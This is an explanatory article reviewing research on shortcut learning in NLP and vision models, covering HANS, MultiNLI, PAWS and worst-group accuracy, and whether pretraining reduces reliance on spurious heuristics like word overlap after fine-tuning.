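# Whether pretraining and model scale reduce reliance on spurious heuristics after fine-tuning

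## Shortcuts, counterexamples and the question about pretraining

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right label on most of a model's training examples but does not hold in general. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass under them and then fail on a cow at the beach. One system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases like these, along with others from animal psychology and schools, and argues that they are symptoms of one underlying problem.

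The problem has many names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list several, including simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums), and complain that researchers mostly cite people who use the same term they do. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that these correlations are called "spurious" because they are unstable and tend to change when the data come from a different source.

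Most language models and many vision models have already trained on a broad range of other data before they learn a new task. Since 2019, researchers have been testing whether this pretraining, or a much larger model, reduces reliance on shortcuts. The answer seems to depend a great deal on whether the task's training data include any examples that contradict the shortcut.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

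Pretraining is training on broad data before the task. Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, are pretrained to predict hidden words in a large body of text, so the data need no human labels. Image models may be pretrained on labelled photographs or, in some later systems, on billions of pictures with their captions. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

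Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on data for one task, while a model trained from scratch starts from random weights and sees only the task data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, from linear probing, which adjusts only the final layer. The paper concentrates on full fine-tuning because it usually gives better accuracy on data like the training data.

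### One task and two rules

Much of the evidence from language comes from natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that if the premise is true the hypothesis must be true as well. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give this pair:

- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
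- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The correct label is entailment. A model could get there by working out who paid whom. It could also get there by noticing that every word of the hypothesis already appears in the premise, and answering "entailment" whenever that happens. Now swap the two people in the premise:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

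The words still match, but the first sentence no longer entails the second. Word overlap is the shortcut here. The intended feature, the property that determines the correct label, is whether the first sentence entails the second. Each can be present or absent, which gives four kinds of example (the pairs in the bottom row are made up for illustration).

| | Intended feature present | Intended feature absent |
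|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut present** | "The judge was paid by the actor" / "The actor paid the judge". Entailment. Both rules give the right label. | "The actor was paid by the judge" / "The actor paid the judge". No entailment. The shortcut gives the wrong label. **This cell tells the two rules apart.** |
| **Shortcut absent** | "The judge was paid by the actor" / "Somebody paid the judge". Entailment. | "The judge was paid by the actor" / "The doctor slept". No entailment. |

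A training example from the top right cell is a counterexample to the shortcut. Such examples are usually scarce. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by McCoy and colleagues in MultiNLI, a standard training collection for this task, where about 90% of the pairs with full word overlap are labeled "entailment". A model that predicts entailment whenever the words fully overlap is therefore right on about 90% of those pairs.

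If there are no counterexamples at all, nothing in the data favours one rule over the other. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing once position no longer goes with shape. A person would have sorted the pictures by shape, but position fitted the training pictures just as well, and no test on pictures with the same layout could have shown which rule the network had learned.

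The overlap rule, as McCoy and colleagues define it, covers only pairs whose words match. The entailed pairs without overlap, in the bottom left cell of the table, therefore test only a stricter rule that also gives "no entailment" whenever the words don't match. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) point out in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* that a researcher can generate misleading-overlap pairs in bulk from sentence templates, whereas entailed pairs without overlap probably need a human writer. Most work on the subject adds only misleading-overlap pairs.

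Jha and colleagues tested whether the kind of counterexample matters, using a small network with no pretraining. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature ranged in difficulty from "the number 1 occurs somewhere" to "two neighbouring numbers are the same". They began with 200,000 examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature agreed, then added between zero and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind. Adding examples with the shortcut alone made the network better at rejecting the shortcut, but had no significant effect overall on its accuracy where the intended feature appeared alone, so the network was learning to reject the shortcut without necessarily learning the intended feature.

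The difficulty of the intended feature made a large difference. When the feature was just the presence of the number 1, the network learned it even with one shortcut-only example for every 10,000 in which the two features appeared together. When the network had to find neighbouring duplicates, equal numbers of the two kinds of example were not enough unless the training data also contained many examples of the intended feature alone. The task was synthetic and the network tiny, so the exact ratios should not be applied to language. But the result suggests that pretraining might reduce the number of counterexamples needed by making features such as "who did what to whom" easy to detect.

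### Three measures

Average accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut, because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same shortcut. Researchers use three other measures, each with a weakness.

A challenge set is test data built so that the shortcut fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each score 95% on an ordinary entailment test, and a researcher then writes 200 pairs with full word overlap and no entailment. Model A labels 10 of them correctly and model B labels 170, giving accuracies of 5% and 85%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so model A must be applying the wrong rule consistently.

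The researcher still needs, as a control, some overlapping pairs in which the first sentence does entail the second. Otherwise, a model that ignored its input and always answered "no entailment" would score 100% on those 200 pairs. McCoy and colleagues included both kinds of pair for each rule they tested in their challenge set, HANS.

Worst-group accuracy uses ordinary test data but splits it up. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of the correct label and the feature that misleads the model, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 pairs:

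| Group | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailment | 480 | 479 | 99.8% |
| No overlap, no entailment | 470 | 469 | 99.8% |
| Overlap, no entailment | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95%, but worst-group accuracy is 4%. The rare group makes up only a twentieth of the test, so getting almost all of it wrong lowers the average by less than five points.

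Real models take such shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An image network fine-tuned in the usual way, but stopped early, reached 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on its worst group. When training ran to the end, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. Training longer raised worst-group accuracy by more than fifty points and average accuracy by less than four, so comparing worst-group figures from papers with different training recipes requires care.

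The measure also requires somebody to know the shortcut in advance and label the groups. Because rare groups contain few examples, a single answer can noticeably change the score. In the invented table, one more correct answer would raise the worst-group accuracy by two points. Delzer and Bender found that when the data used to choose between models contain very few examples from the rare groups, the choice becomes unreliable.

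Effective robustness is less direct. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it to deal with a confusion. A model that is better on ordinary test data is usually better on shifted data too (data that someone gathered in another way or another place), so a high score on shifted data may only reflect a better model all round. They therefore fitted a line through the results of many standard models, to predict accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the ordinary data. Effective robustness is how far a model lands above that line:

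effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

In studies of pretraining, the line comes from models trained from scratch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these models always lose 20 points, so those that score 80% on the ordinary test get 60% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% get 70%. A pretrained model that scores 90% on the ordinary test and 78% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of 8 points, because the line predicts 70%. Another pretrained model scores 95% and 75%. Its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 75%, even though it beats all of these scratch-trained models on the shifted test.

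But a shift in the data need not involve the shortcut. If the cows in the new photographs are still standing on grass, a grass detector will keep scoring well. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) checked leading benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that in most of them, accuracy on ordinary and shifted data rises together because the shift leaves harmful shortcuts undisturbed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of shifted test data on which this relationship breaks down, even though it holds for the data as a whole. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse when the data contain noisy labels and irrelevant features, so that models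 with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) argues that a single ordinary test set doesn't allow a fair comparison of models with different training data. Controlling for accuracy on several test sets, which covered the kinds of data each model had trained on, reduced the apparent advantage of models trained on captioned images. A gain in effective robustness from pretraining is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts than a gain on a well-built challenge set or on the worst group.

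### Three questions about pretraining

"Does pretraining reduce reliance on shortcuts?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does pretraining lower the number of counterexamples that a model needs before it adopts the intended feature?
2. Does it change which feature the model prefers when there are no counterexamples?
3. Does it make the intended solution cheaper?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained from scratch needs 2,000 counterexamples to reach 90% on a challenge set and a pretrained model needs 100, but that both score 3% with no counterexamples. Pretraining has cut the number of counterexamples needed by a factor of twenty without changing the model's preference for the shortcut. This is a big improvement for someone who knows the shortcut and can write a hundred counterexamples, but it helps very little for someone who doesn't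 know the shortcut exists.

Which feature a model prefers when its training data has no counterexamples depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions it brings to the data through its design, training method and starting weights. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it could well change the preference. But a model can have information about a feature without using it. Lovering and colleagues start from the finding that other researchers could recover who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, even though the fine-tuned model relied on word overlap. Natural datasets make the preference hard to test because they tend to contain a few accidental counterexamples, as MultiNLI does. A pretrained model that does well after training on MultiNLI may have preferred the intended feature all along, or may have learned to use it from just those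 few examples.

A model may end up with one solution rather than another because that solution has a lower total when we add how badly it fits the training examples to how much complexity the model needs to carry it out. The total for a shortcut plus memorised exceptions can be lower than the total for the intended rule when there are few exceptions, and higher when there are many.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, apply this idea informally when they suggest that very large models may rely on the shortcut because it leaves them fewer examples to memorise. Pretraining could make the intended rule easier to learn, but still no easier than the shortcut. The model would then still rely on the shortcut if there were no counterexamples, but it would need fewer of them to learn the intended rule instead.

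## 2019: BERT learns to follow word overlap

After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT correctly labels about 84% of new sentence pairs from the same collection. McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, HANS, to test whether BERT and three older models reached such scores by working out what the sentences mean or by matching words. All four models made the errors that word matching predicts, though BERT made slightly fewer than the others.

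### Three nested shortcuts

HANS targets three shortcuts, each with its own kind of failure:

- **Lexical overlap:** the word-matching rule from the example of the judge and the actor. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced".
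- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept".

Each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it. A clause in the premise is a run of consecutive words, and that run contains only words from the premise, so a model that follows the overlap rule will make all three kinds of mistake.

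McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because MultiNLI rewards them. They counted the training pairs that support and contradict each one (each row includes the pairs in the rows below it):

| Shortcut | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

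MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, and the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule make up about one in every 1,500. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in training accuracy.

Even 261 overstates the evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of these pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" / "I care". A model can keep the overlap rule and still get those right by adding a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" / "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

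McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, had already observed the negation shortcut in a pilot with 88 pairs like "The Knights believed the story was awful" / "The Knights believed the story". They tested five recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. The networks got between 3% and 24% of the pairs right, and most of those had a negation word in the premise. Deleting the negation words lowered accuracy to between 0% and 3%. One of the networks had first been trained to predict words in ordinary text, an early and much smaller version of BERT's pretraining. It scored 6%, then 0% without the negations. A network whose sentence-reading part had kept its random starting weights scored 3%, then 1%, so this amount of pretraining made almost no difference.

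### Templates and controls

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each shortcut has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran".

Templates can introduce shortcuts of their own. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose a vocabulary for HANS in which every noun makes sense with every verb, such as doctors, senators and lawyers who see, call and advise each other. A model trained only on examples with "believed" before a noun, as in "I believed the man", would have little basis for interpreting "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", so for pairs of this sort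 they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. They also kept the three sets of pairs separate, so that the overlap pairs, for example, never test the narrower subsequence rule.

Three linguists who didn't know about the project scored 97%, which suggests that the sentences aren't simply too hard. Crowd workers scored 76%, well below the 92% that other researchers had measured for such workers on MultiNLI, but they don't seem to have followed the overlap rule. Their accuracy was 75% when the right answer was "entailment" and 77% when it wasn't, while someone following the rule would have got nearly everything right in the first case and nearly everything wrong in the second.

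### Four models, one pattern of errors

The four models process sentences differently. Decomposable Attention ignores word order. ESIM is a recurrent network. SPINN uses a parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases, to build up the meaning of a sentence. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates all the words in its input to one another. It is the only one of the four with large-scale pretraining on text.

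All four models were trained on MultiNLI, which labels each pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "no entailment", so the researchers counted "contradiction" and "neutral" as "no entailment". When the right answer was "entailment", the models scored between 93% and 100% on each group of pairs. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs where each shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on those HANS pairs.

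| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap pairs | Subsequence pairs | Constituent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT got 16% of the overlap pairs right, far more than the other models, but its correct answers came from only some of the templates. It got 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on swaps of subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge".

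Results on the constituent pairs were just as uneven. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labeled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed in 49% of cases, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced". Understanding "if" is enough to reject both conclusions, so the 49% probably reflects something narrower than an understanding of conditionals.

### Did BERT lack the syntax, or not use it?

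BERT may have scored 0% on swaps because it couldn't distinguish subjects from objects, or it may have been able to but MultiNLI didn't require it to use the distinction. McCoy and colleagues favour the second explanation, and their argument relies on an experiment by another researcher.

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested BERT before any fine-tuning. He hid the verb in a sentence and compared the scores BERT gave to its singular and plural forms, such as "is" and "are" in "the game that the guard hates is bad". To choose reliably, a model has to find the verb's subject, even when other nouns stand in between. On Wikipedia sentences with one to four such nouns, all differing in number from the subject, BERT chose correctly 96% to 97% of the time. Goldberg also used nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical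 type so that meaning can't help. On these, the smaller of the two BERT models scored 83% and the larger 80%.

So the pretrained BERT could apparently find subjects. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which is much smaller than the pretraining data, is unlikely to have destroyed this ability. They think the model probably still had the information, but the training pairs didn't make clear that it mattered for entailment.

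This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether the fine-tuned model kept the ability they assume survived. The evidence about the pretrained model has also weakened. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) ran a finer-grained test with nonsense sentences and found that BERT did well on simple structures but failed with even one distracting noun between subject and verb. Some of its success on natural sentences may therefore come from knowing which words tend to go together. I don't think this makes the first explanation for the swaps more plausible, since "The judge called the lawyer" has a very simple structure. The finding matters more for the HANS pairs with relative clauses.

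SPINN trained on the same examples as ESIM and Decomposable Attention but did better on the subsequence and constituent pairs, so MultiNLI must contain some signal against the shortcuts that a model with the right structure can pick up. The signal is weak, though, because SPINN still gave the wrong answer on about nine in ten of those pairs, even with the grammatical structure of every sentence as input.

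The comparison doesn't show what pretraining contributed, because BERT differs from the other three models in both its architecture and the amount of text it has seen. McCoy and colleagues say they can't separate the two. Doing so would require training a transformer of the same design on MultiNLI alone.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

To test whether the training data were at fault, McCoy and colleagues added another 30,000 pairs to MultiNLI. They generated these from the same thirty types of template as HANS, but none was identical to a HANS pair. The new pairs made the training set about 8% larger and included some 15,000 counterexamples, compared with the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule in the original set.

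BERT then scored 100% on all six groups of HANS pairs (three shortcuts, each with right and wrong cases), while its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM, which has no comparable pretraining, also scored 99% to 100% on HANS. Decomposable Attention scored only 26% on the overlap pairs where the answer is "no entailment", which makes sense because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish who called whom.

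But a model could get these scores by memorising thirty templates. To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty types and testing on those six. BERT improved greatly on some of the types left out. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, even though the added data contained no such swaps. On pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker", it rose from 22% to 98%.

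Other results suggest that BERT had swapped one shortcut for another. Passive sentences show this most clearly:

- When the added data contained only passives with the answer "no entailment", BERT got 0% on passives where the answer was "entailment". Before the extra training it had got all of those right.
- When the added data contained only passives with the answer "entailment", it got 0% on the other kind.

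In both cases BERT seems to have learned to give passive premises whichever label they had in the added pairs. It made a similar mistake with pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran", where the second sentence does follow from the first. When the added data included neither these pairs nor their counterparts with "if" and "unless", BERT rejected the clause regardless of the word that introduced it. Its accuracy on the "because" pairs fell from 100% to 3%, while it now scored 100% on the counterparts.

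The same experiments allow a rough comparison with models that lack BERT's pretraining. Averaging the paper's figures over the fifteen left-out types where the answer is "no entailment" gives an accuracy of 56% for BERT, 35% for ESIM and 34% for SPINN. Where the answer is "entailment", BERT and ESIM are nearly level, at 73% and 71%, so BERT's advantage doesn't come from answering "no" more often. BERT generalized better to new sentence types, although the comparison mixes pretraining with architecture.

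McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another group's sentence pairs, which swap the two things being compared, in the style of "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". Adding the HANS-like data raised BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rule fails from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The gain may have been smaller for long sentences because HANS sentences are mostly short.

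### The same BERT, a hundred times

Each of these BERT figures comes from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and the random starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the label.

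On MultiNLI the runs were nearly indistinguishable, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS they were very different:

| HANS pairs where the answer is "no entailment" | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
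| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The 0% on swaps now looks partly like bad luck, since the average run got 19%. BERT's lead over the older models on overlap pairs is better supported, because even the worst of its 100 runs scored 5%, against 1% or 2% for the others (though each of those ran only once). BERT has no lead on the subsequence pairs, where its mean of 5% is about the same as SPINN's 6%.

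The best runs could tell the two kinds of overlap pair apart some of the time. Their accuracy was 55% on the pairs where the answer is not "entailment", and every run got at least 93% on the pairs where it is, whereas a model that guessed would get about half of both kinds right. The best runs had the same pretrained weights and the same few counterexamples as the runs that failed. This supports the view that BERT had much of the syntax it needed and that MultiNLI only weakly favoured using it.

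McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different solutions fit MultiNLI equally well, so small random differences determine which one a training run reaches. They propose either models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a simpler pattern found by Juneja and colleagues, in which runs that do well on the overlap pairs and runs that do badly lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. A little more training on the same data may not move a run out of the wrong basin.

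Larger models may vary even more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the smaller and larger BERT on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of test-set error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The experiment measured ordinary accuracy, not reliance on a shortcut, but it is a good reason to distrust a comparison of model sizes based on one run of each.

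### What researchers believed at the end of 2019

HANS appeared during a run of apparent successes for language models. By October 2019, five systems based on BERT had beaten the human score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks that includes MultiNLI. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Sam Bowman, who led the creation of GLUE, said that BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" but didn't understand English in a comprehensive and robust way. Tal Linzen, who co-created HANS, wanted to know to what extent such models were just "picking up weird tricks".

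Researchers found similar problems on other tasks. Niven and Kao had BERT scoring 77% on a test of argument comprehension where untrained people average 80%, but they found that picking the answer containing "not" was right 61% of the time. When they rebuilt the data so that such cues no longer helped, BERT dropped to 53%, about the level of guessing. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, found that BERT also used superficial cues on COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning.

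Most proposed remedies concerned data. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Heinzerling argued that researchers should assume a successful model has learned nothing useful until they have ruled out shortcuts, for instance by removing part of the input and checking that the score falls. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington told Quanta Magazine that filtering repetitive and misleading examples out of a dataset can lower BERT's score significantly but people's scores much less. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, was less hopeful about data alone, because a fine-tuned BERT models one task or even one dataset, and no dataset covers every case.

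Several methods from 2019 tried to get more out of the existing training data by using a weak model to find the pairs that a shortcut handles badly, then giving those pairs more weight. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports overall HANS scores between 64.0% and 69.2% for these methods, against 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are modest, since a model that always answered "entailment" would get 50%. The paper's own method fine-tunes BERT a second time on 63,390 MultiNLI pairs that a simple word-matching model never learned or learned and then forgot. That raised the score to 70.5%, while a second round on the same number of random pairs reached only 63.6%. MultiNLI evidently contained more evidence against the shortcut than ordinary fine-tuning was using.

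McCoy and colleagues had compared 261 counterexamples, many of them easy to explain away, with about 15,000 more made from templates. They explicitly left open how many BERT needed between those two extremes.

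## 2020: Pretrained models learn from a few counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues couldn't tell whether BERT's lead over older models on HANS came from its pretraining or its architecture. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) separated the two by also training BERT's architecture from random weights. Without pretraining, the network did no better on HANS than a model that answers "entailment" every time. They traced the pretrained models' advantage to the rare pairs in MultiNLI that contradict the overlap rule.

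### The same network with and without pretraining

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models: BERT base, BERT large, RoBERTa base and RoBERTa large. BERT base has 110 million weights and BERT large has 340 million, and both were pretrained on 16 GB of text. RoBERTa, a later model, has the same architecture and comes in the same two sizes, but was pretrained on about 160 GB. The researchers also trained a fifth model, BERT base with random starting weights. They trained each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version that did best on ordinary held-out pairs. They averaged all results over five random seeds.

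Their second task was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. QQP has 364,000 training pairs. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever both questions consist of the same words. This works for "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", but it fails on many pairs in the challenge set, PAWS, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

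| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| ESIM, no pretraining (figures from other studies) | 78.1% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

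The HANS figures include the half of the dataset where "entailment" is the right answer, so a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50%. This makes the pretrained models look better than they are. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned the base versions again and reported the two halves separately. Their BERT scored 63.9% overall, with 98.5% on the entailed pairs and 29.3% on the others, where the overlap rule fails. RoBERTa scored 73.3% overall, with 98.5% on the entailed pairs and 48.2% on the others.

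On PAWS, pretraining hardly helped. BERT base scored 4.5 points below the same network with random weights, and only RoBERTa base scored above that random-weight network, by two points. All the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa large also varied a lot between runs, even on ordinary QQP pairs, so its low scores may be partly due to chance.

### Removing the counterexamples

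Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models do better on HANS because they learn more from the few similar sentence pairs in MultiNLI. If so, removing those pairs from the training data should remove the gain. Another explanation is that a model that has read a lot of varied text may be able to handle kinds of sentence pair that its task data don't contain.

They tested this as follows:

1. For each non-entailed pair in MultiNLI, compute the overlap, which is the percentage of words in the hypothesis that also appear in the premise.
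2. Sort these pairs from the highest overlap to the lowest.
3. Delete pairs from the top of the list and fine-tune each model on what remains. Repeat this with more and more pairs deleted.
4. As a control, delete the same number of training pairs at random.

Deleting examples at random did not change HANS accuracy. Deleting from the top of the list lowered it for every model. After 6.4% had been removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, like the models with no pretraining. RoBERTa large was slightly more robust than the rest.

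In the text of the published version, Tu and colleagues describe the 6.4% as a share of the counterexamples, but the caption of their graph refers to a fraction of the training data. The caption is probably right, because there are only 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, and 6.4% of those would be 47 pairs, whereas 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalize from rare examples in the training data but don't extrapolate to patterns absent from it. Pretraining reduced the number of counterexamples a model needs, but the removal test gives little evidence that it changed how most of these models behave without any counterexamples. Rajaee and colleagues report that BERT had no bias towards either label before fine-tuning. A few training pairs were enough to produce a bias towards "entailment", and balancing those pairs for overlap partly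 prevented this, so the shortcut seems to come from the task data.

### 727 counterexamples or 261?

McCoy and colleagues had counted 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule in MultiNLI, apparently using the same definition as Tu and colleagues. Neither paper specifies when two words count as the same, which could easily affect the total. For example, "Care" may or may not match "care", and "don't" may count as one word or two. A word that appears twice in the hypothesis may need to appear twice in the premise, or once may be enough. Tu and colleagues also report two different counts of counterexamples for QQP, 247 in one place and 228 in another.

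About nine in ten of the 466 additional MultiNLI pairs belong to HANS's general overlap category, where the words of the hypothesis don't form an unbroken run in the premise. Tu and colleagues place 85% of their 727 pairs, or about 618, in this category rather than in the narrower subsequence or constituent categories, while McCoy and colleagues counted 189. A more lenient matching rule could produce this pattern by including long premises that happen to contain all the hypothesis's words. Even on the higher count, only about one training pair in 540 is a counterexample.

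The counts by category are also a check on the main claim. If models learn from the counterexamples in MultiNLI, they should do best on the parts of HANS for which MultiNLI has the most counterexamples. The table combines McCoy and colleagues' counts, with each narrower category subtracted from the broader one, and Tu and colleagues' accuracies. A model that always follows the shortcut would score 50%.

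| Part of HANS | Counterexamples in MultiNLI | BERT base | RoBERTa base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 189 | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Constituent | 58 | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| Subsequence | 14 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

The order is as expected for both models, but three rows are weak evidence because the sentences in each part may also differ in difficulty. RoBERTa scored 63.9% on the subsequence pairs with only 14 direct counterexamples, which suggests that it can apply some of what it learns from one kind of counterexample to another.

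### Why PAWS barely improves

QQP also contains counterexamples, so pretrained models should have improved on PAWS. Tu and colleagues think that the number of counterexamples needed depends on how hard the pattern is to learn, and that PAWS is much harder than HANS.

To test this, they left out QQP and fine-tuned models only on the challenge data, using up to 11,990 pairs from PAWS or the same number from HANS. On HANS, all the models quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with the full training set. Thousands of PAWS pairs weren't enough for the pretrained models to master the task, so some 250 similar pairs among 364,000 others are unlikely to be enough.

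PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2. Their grammar is also more complex, with parse trees (diagrams of how words group into phrases) that average 11.4 levels against 7.5. Within PAWS, BERT base and RoBERTa base both became less accurate as sentences got longer and parse trees got taller.

This explanation fits what Jha and colleagues had found with sequences of numbers, where harder intended features needed far more counterexamples. But the comparison with HANS probably exaggerates the difference, because a model can score 100% on HANS by memorising its templates. PAWS has no templates, since it was made by swapping words in existing sentences and having people check the results. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also note that some of QQP's labels are wrong, and even a few dozen wrong labels could do a lot of damage if they fell among its 250 or so counterexamples.

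### Rare examples take longer to learn

Tu and colleagues tracked BERT base during fine-tuning and found that accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI and QQP pairs levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth.

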